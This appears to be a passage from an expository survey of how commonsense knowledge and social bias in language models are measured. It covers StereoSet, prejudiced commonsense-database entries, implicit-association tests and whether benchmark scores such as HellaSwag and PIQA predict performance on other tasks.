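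Another difference is the step from a group to an individual, and it explains more of the cases. Suppose that 20% of software developers are shy, compared with 10% of other people (again, invented numbers). A model that learned this association would have learned something true, but anyone who assumed that a particular developer was shy would be wrong four times out of five. By contrast, assuming that a particular bear has fur is almost never wrong. Even when a generalisation holds for most of a group, one can usually check whether it is true of a particular person, and that person can reasonably object to being judged without such a check.

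StereoSet includes both comparisons between groups, such as the sentence about girls and boys, and conclusions about an individual, such as the one about the Arab man. Preferring the stereotype is a more serious mistake when the item is about an individual, but the stereotype score counts both kinds equally.

### Prejudice in commonsense databases

Some entries in commonsense databases are plainly prejudiced. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues found ConceptNet entries that link "lawyer" to "dishonest" and list brainwashing as a use for a church. They also examined GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken mostly from websites, which includes a sentence calling lawyers a "registered menace to society".

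To estimate how common such entries are, they collected over 100,000 ConceptNet entries and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that mention any of 329 groups, most of them from StereoSet. They hid the group's name and ran two classifiers. One judged whether the sentence was positive or negative in tone, and the other whether it showed high or low regard for the group. These are the shares that the classifiers marked as either favourable or unfavourable:

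| Database | By tone | By regard |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% |

These figures count favourable entries, such as a sentence calling British people brilliant, so they are not rates of prejudice. The classifiers were also unreliable when compared with human labels on a sample of ConceptNet entries. The regard classifier found 70% of the entries that people had labelled as prejudiced, but only 34% of the entries it marked had that label, so it marked about twice as many as people did (0.70/0.34). The tone classifier found only 26% of the prejudiced entries, and 53% of those it marked had the label, so it marked about half as many as people did. The human labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

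Even a small share of bad entries matters if researchers treat the whole database as correct. Anyone who writes test questions from ConceptNet, the source for CommonsenseQA, has to keep the entry about churches out of the answer key. Mehrabi and colleagues found similar problems in COMeT, a model trained on ConceptNet to produce new commonsense statements. Removing the marked entries before training reduced the bias, but people rated the resulting statements as worse. Because the classifiers were so inaccurate, the filter probably removed a good deal of ordinary knowledge too.

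### Bias in models that pass explicit tests

Developers now train chat models not to express stereotypes, and direct questions reveal few. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions without giving it enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

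They then tried an indirect test, modelled on one that psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names or groups after each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words to do with weddings and seven to do with offices. If Julia gets *a* of the wedding words and Ben gets *b* of the office words, the bias score is:

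$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{a}{7} + \frac{b}{7} - 1$$

The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if the words are evenly divided and −1 if every word goes against it. In one run, GPT-4 had to choose "black" or "white" for sixteen words. It put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, so it scored 1.

Average scores across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others differed reliably from zero for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, but not always in the expected direction. On sexual orientation, for example, the scores favoured gay people.

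As in a multiple-choice test, even a slight preference could produce a perfect score. The model may also answer as if the task were to identify what people usually associate.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Decisions were less biased than associations, but they were still reliably biased on 19 of the 21 topics. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time, and it usually agreed that a female student should study science, so comparing two people seems to increase the bias.

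GPT-4's associations also predicted its decisions. With each one-point rise in the bias score, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times higher. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt for this analysis, so pairing Ben with office words may have influenced its later decision.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In February 2026, Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier study and ran each one 50 times per model and setting. The table shows the average bias scores:

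| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | the same model | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | the same model | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | the same model, told to reason | 0.462 | 0.461 |

With reasoning, the average over all four rows fell from 0.488 to 0.299, but almost all of the drop came from two rows. The OpenAI comparison is also between two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.1 provides the best evidence that reasoning can reduce the score, and Gemini provides the best evidence that it doesn't always do so.

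Apsel and Jones then checked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. The models sorted pleasant and unpleasant words between pairs like these, and their preference for the usual pairing did not change significantly with reasoning. So reasoning didn't simply make the models ignore which words usually appear together. Apsel and Jones suggest that it gives some models a chance to apply the values their developers trained into them, although they did not examine the written reasoning.

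If they are right, Claude Opus 4.1 can set an association aside when it has a reason to, as a person can. Here the reason is that using the association would be unfair, whereas in the car wash question the usual answer wouldn't work. The lower score still doesn't show that the model has lost the association or that it would make fairer decisions, which this study did not test.

### Measuring common sense by agreement

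If it is hard to settle whether a belief is true or harmful, one could instead count it as common sense when most people share it. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, developed a way to measure this. They collected 4,407 statements from sources that included ConceptNet, books of aphorisms, news reports and political campaign emails. Each of 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, rated 50 of the statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

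For a statement that a share *p* of people agree with, the consensus score *c* measures how close they are to unanimity, in either direction. The awareness score *a* is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The statement's overall score, which Whiting and Watts call its commonsensicality, combines the two:

$$c = 2\,|p - 0.5| \qquad\qquad m = \sqrt{c \times a}$$

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 thought most others would agree. The statement therefore scored 0.73 for consensus, 0.95 for awareness and 0.83 overall. The median statement scored 0.70. Plain factual statements about the physical world scored higher than opinions and figures of speech.

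Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and politics made little difference to how closely a person's answers matched the majority's, but that people who were good at inferring what others are thinking matched more closely.

Whiting and Watts also estimated how many beliefs a large group holds in common. Liu (2024) reports in a reading-group presentation, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, that only about 8% of people shared the same views on a quarter of a sample of 50 statements, and almost nobody shared the same views on half. Each person had rated few statements, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict the missing answers. The model tended to overestimate agreement, but the researchers had chosen the 50 statements to range from the widely accepted to the disputed. The result shows that people disagree about much of what somebody considers obvious, but it doesn't show that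 they disagree about simple facts, such as that a ball is round.

### Language models compared with the majority

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models the same two questions. They scored each model and each person on how often their own answer matched the human majority's and how often they correctly predicted the majority's answer.

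Twenty-five of the models ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model from 2022, did about as well as GPT-4.

The researchers also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then scored each statement in that population and compared the result with the human score. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. A model that captured people's views perfectly could exceed 0.60, because each half had only about twelve ratings per statement.

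A model can rank low without lacking common sense. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", so a model that disagreed lost credit, even though nine people also disagreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, and both answers seem sensible. Almost all the models did better on facts and on statements about the physical world.

### Why agreement doesn't make a belief true

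Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as true in their measure depends entirely on what people say is true. This avoids relying on one test-writer's opinion, but a popular mistake gets the same score as a popular truth. For example, the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem would have a consensus of at least 0.6.

The measure can also count a stereotype as common sense. For example, 89% of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and every rater expected most others to agree, so the statement scores 0.88, well above the median. A model has to accept the statement to get full credit. If the same belief were a StereoSet item, the ideal model would show no preference for it. Yet StereoSet also selects its items by agreement, keeping only those in which most of the checkers recognised the stereotype.

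Asking two questions does help with stereotypes that people know but reject. Suppose 20% of people agree that lawyers are dishonest, but 70% expect most others to agree. Most people disagree, so only 30% predicted the majority view correctly, and the statement scores just 0.42. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from Whiting and Watts's laboratory, reports that people do make this kind of mistake, consistently overestimating how many others agree with statements about religion.

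The measure offers no such protection when most people sincerely believe the stereotype, and members of the group concerned may have little influence on the result. About 8% of the participants were Black, so a statement about Black people would have had about two Black raters out of 23 on average. A survey can show that a belief about accountants or lawyers is common, but deciding whether it is knowledge requires evidence about accountants or lawyers themselves, and a test that treats the majority's answer as correct doesn't provide that evidence.

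## Do commonsense scores predict performance on other tasks?

A developer who reads that a model scored 90% on PIQA usually wants to know whether it can handle everyday problems that aren't in PIQA. Psychologists use the term "criterion validity" for how well a test score predicts performance on something else that depends on the same ability, as when a college-entrance score predicts first-year grades. If commonsense benchmarks measure a general ability to reason about everyday life, the models that score best on them should also do well on other tasks that need that ability.

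In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans tested this on 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT), with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model took WinoGrande, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PIQA, along with a repaired version of each. Two of the repaired versions, GoldenSwag and a shortened SocialIQA, leave out faulty questions. The other two, WinoWhat and a version of PIQA, use new wording. The models also took three control tests that need little common sense, covering English grammar, graduate-level science, and logic and mathematics.

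### The eight other tasks

One of the tasks is about false beliefs. John puts a book in a box, someone else moves it to a basket, and the model has to complete "John thinks the book is in the ...". The answer is the box if John was away during the move and the basket if he was there. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the same 192 passages, 16 versions of each of 12 stories. The best of the 41 open models they tested got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people.

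Another task, TRIP, tests physical plausibility: a model must pick which of two stories could happen. In an example from *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021), Ann unplugs the telephone in both stories. At the end of one she writes in a book, and at the end of the other she hears the telephone ring.

A third is TimeDial, which has questions about times and ages in conversations. The other five tasks are about feelings and implied meaning. The model has to identify a speaker's emotion, the type of sarcasm in a remark, what a sentence implies ("some guests left" suggests that others stayed), what it presupposes ("Ana's brother is tall" presupposes that she has one), or whether "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window.

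### Three ways of comparing the scores

Gevers and Daelemans first ranked the models on each benchmark and each task, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and none of the *n* models are tied:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the models ranked first to fifth on a benchmark rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a task. Four of them are one place off, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

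Two rankings may agree only because some models are better at everything, so the researchers also calculated partial correlations. They predicted each model's rank on the benchmark and on the task from its size, family and control scores, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. This shows, for example, whether models that do better than predicted on HellaSwag also tend to do better than predicted on TRIP.

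Lastly, they fitted a formula to five of the families and used it to predict the task scores of the sixth, repeating this until they had left out each family once. Models in the same family have similar training, so predicting an unfamiliar family is a harder test. With *y*<sub>i</sub> as a model's actual score, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> as the predicted one and *ȳ* as the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

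Perfect predictions give an *R*² of 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

### Repairs barely changed the rankings

Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. This is expected for GoldenSwag and the shortened SocialIQA, since all their questions come from the originals. It also fits the earlier finding that larger models are better both at using HellaSwag's situations and at guessing from the endings alone. If the same models are better at both, removing the questions they can guess won't change the order much.

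WinoWhat was the exception. It predicted performance on one task, the false-belief task, much worse than the original WinoGrande did, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88. One possible reason is that weaker models score close to chance on WinoWhat, so luck largely determines their ranking. For the other three pairs, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable evidence that repairs improved prediction. A repaired test can still better measure how many questions a model really solves, which a ranking doesn't show.

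### Only a few tasks were predictable

The table summarises the results for the original and repaired benchmarks together. The researchers scored most tasks by both accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer and so penalises a model that keeps giving the same answer.

| Task | Items (approximate) | Reliable positive correlations | Best *R*² for an unseen family, by accuracy |
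|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 192 | yes | 0.48 |
| Physical plausibility (TRIP) | 100 | yes | 0.45 |
| What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | no | 0.24 |
| Time in conversations (TimeDial) | 60 | no | above 0 |
| What a sentence implies | 121 | no, and some negative | above 0 for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | 64 | no | above 0 for macro-F1 only |
| Type of sarcasm | 100 | mainly for accuracy | below 0 |
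| Speaker's emotion | 31 | no | below 0 |

Choosing a model by its benchmark score would therefore be risky. A model's rank typically differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with an average of about 7.7 places if the two rankings of the 23 models were unrelated. Even with the best benchmark, only about one of the top three models was also in the top three on a typical task.

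Commonsense scores were more helpful for predicting performance on false beliefs and physical plausibility. Adding them raised the *R*² for false beliefs by 0.77, largely because predictions from model size and the control tests alone were worse than using the average (*R*² = −0.28). For physical plausibility, the *R*² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The *R*² values with commonsense scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three combinations of original and repaired benchmarks.

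The commonsense scores may have helped because they reflect how good a model is overall. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on false beliefs rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but size is a poor guide to quality across model families. In the WinoWhat study, for example, OPT 66B did worse on WinoGrande than the much smaller and newer Gemma 2 9B. A WinoGrande score can show that Gemma is the stronger model even if WinoGrande and the false-belief task share no particular form of reasoning. The control tests were supposed to account for overall quality, but graduate-level science and college mathematics are probably so hard for the weaker models that they mostly guess.

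None of the partial correlations was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, though the one between HellaSwag and TRIP remained large. With only 23 models, two of them in the Mistral family, adjusting for model family leaves little variation. The adjustment could also remove real differences in common sense, if one family outperforms another because it has more of it. So the study neither establishes nor rules out a commonsense ability separate from general ability.

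Gevers and Daelemans suggest that false beliefs and TRIP were more predictable because, as in the benchmarks, the model picks the option that fits a described situation. TRIP is much like HellaSwag and PIQA and may have the same weakness. Storks and colleagues found that fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa picked the possible story up to 78% of the time, but got the story, the two conflicting sentences and the physical facts behind the conflict all right in at most 11% of cases. A correlation with TRIP accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks measure reasoning about physical events.

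Small task sets could explain some of the failures. The emotion task has 31 items, so a model's score has a margin of error of up to about 18 points either way, enough to change how models rank. *CEI* (2026), which introduced the task, has 300 items, but Gevers and Daelemans removed those with ambiguous labels. Small samples don't explain all the failures, because the tasks on what a sentence implies and takes for granted had more items than TRIP and were harder to predict.

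### Benchmarks rarely predicted their own domain best

If SocialIQA measures social common sense, its scores should predict performance on tasks about beliefs and emotions better than on the one about unplugged telephones. Likewise, PIQA and HellaSwag scores should best predict performance on tasks about physical and everyday events. Gevers and Daelemans grouped the benchmarks and tasks by subject to check this.

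Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks in their own group than with tasks in other groups. Physical and everyday events came closest to the expected pattern, though not on every comparison. The grouping is debatable because the researchers assumed all four benchmarks were relevant to implied meaning, which none was written to test. Still, the results give little support for reading a SocialIQA score as a measure of social reasoning in particular.

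Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar lack of separation on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. They counted HellaSwag as a reasoning benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to one another.

Gevers and Daelemans tested only models from 2022 to 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues partly address this limitation. They included models of up to 685 billion parameters, and their findings held for models released before and after October 2024. But they did not test the tasks about implied meaning, so nobody has yet shown whether commonsense scores predict performance on those tasks any better for the leading models of 2026.

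### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Comparing different models can't separate common sense from everything else that makes one model better than another. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, instead trained a system built from RoBERTa on one commonsense benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. They reasoned that a model with common sense shouldn't lose much accuracy when the benchmark changes, whichever one it trained on. They later published this line of work as Shen and Kejriwal (2023), *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*.

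The benchmarks were HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA, aNLI and CycIC. In aNLI, the model picks the more likely explanation for two observations. CycIC contains general questions, such as what comes right after 2 p.m. The first four columns give the 2020 results, in percent. The last column, calculated from those results, shows the average share of the above-chance score that remained when the system had been trained on a different benchmark.

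| Tested on | Guessing | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50.0 | 75.6 | 62.8–70.2 | 70 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 83.5 | 49.0–61.1 | 54 |
| aNLI | 50.0 | 81.9 | 62.8–68.8 | 53 |
| SocialIQA | 33.3 | 76.9 | 49.3–53.1 | 41 |
| CycIC | 20.0 | 81.1 | 35.1–50.8 | 36 |

Accuracy fell in all twenty combinations. Kejriwal and Shen measured the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

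$$\text{Loss} = \frac{A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{same}}}$$

By this measure PIQA lost only 7% to 17%, but the formula makes the loss look small because guessing alone gets half of PIQA right. The last column is a fairer comparison. PIQA still lost the least, perhaps partly because a model can answer many of its questions from the options alone. Training on any multiple-choice test might make a model better at spotting the odd option.

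The subject of the training questions seemed to matter little. The system scored 51.5% on SocialIQA after training on HellaSwag, which covers many everyday activities, and 51.0% after training on PIQA, which is about physical objects. Kejriwal and Shen concluded that the system had probably learned biases in the particular dataset it trained on, and that high scores shouldn't be taken as progress towards humanlike common sense.

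However, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues found in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning teaches a model both the content and the structure of a task. A system trained to choose between two explanations may do badly on CycIC's five options because the format is different, regardless of what it knows about everyday life.

The scores that remained above chance don't prove that common sense transferred either, because some of the knowledge came from pretraining. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large scored 50% on HellaSwag's video questions without fine-tuning. That is close to the lowest score in the HellaSwag row, though the questions and the system weren't quite the same. Shen acknowledges in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* not having checked whether the findings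 apply to GPT-type models, which can be tested this way without fine-tuning.

### A single ability called common sense?

If success on commonsense benchmarks came from a single ability, a high score should predict success on a wide range of other tasks that need that ability. The score should also improve predictions based on general ability alone, and training on one benchmark should help with the others. The evidence for each of these predictions is weak or mixed. A higher HellaSwag score is therefore some evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence that it will understand an indirect request.

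General ability explains the results somewhat better, although not perfectly. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single statistical factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all eight benchmarks with enough data, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The weakest, at 0.42, was between WinoGrande and a mathematics test. But if general ability were the whole explanation, all eight of Gevers and Daelemans's tasks should have been predictable, unless noise hid the connection.

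A general factor need not reflect a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one underlying capacity causes it. Models trained on similar text with similar methods could improve at many separate skills together, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second group had only four models, so the drop is at most weak evidence that abilities are separating.

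A weak link between commonsense scores and performance on other tasks doesn't show that models lack common sense, or that common sense is many unrelated skills. A model with common sense could still fail to identify a type of sarcasm just because it doesn't know how the researchers define the types. And if all the models had the everyday knowledge a task needs, differences in that knowledge couldn't explain which did best.
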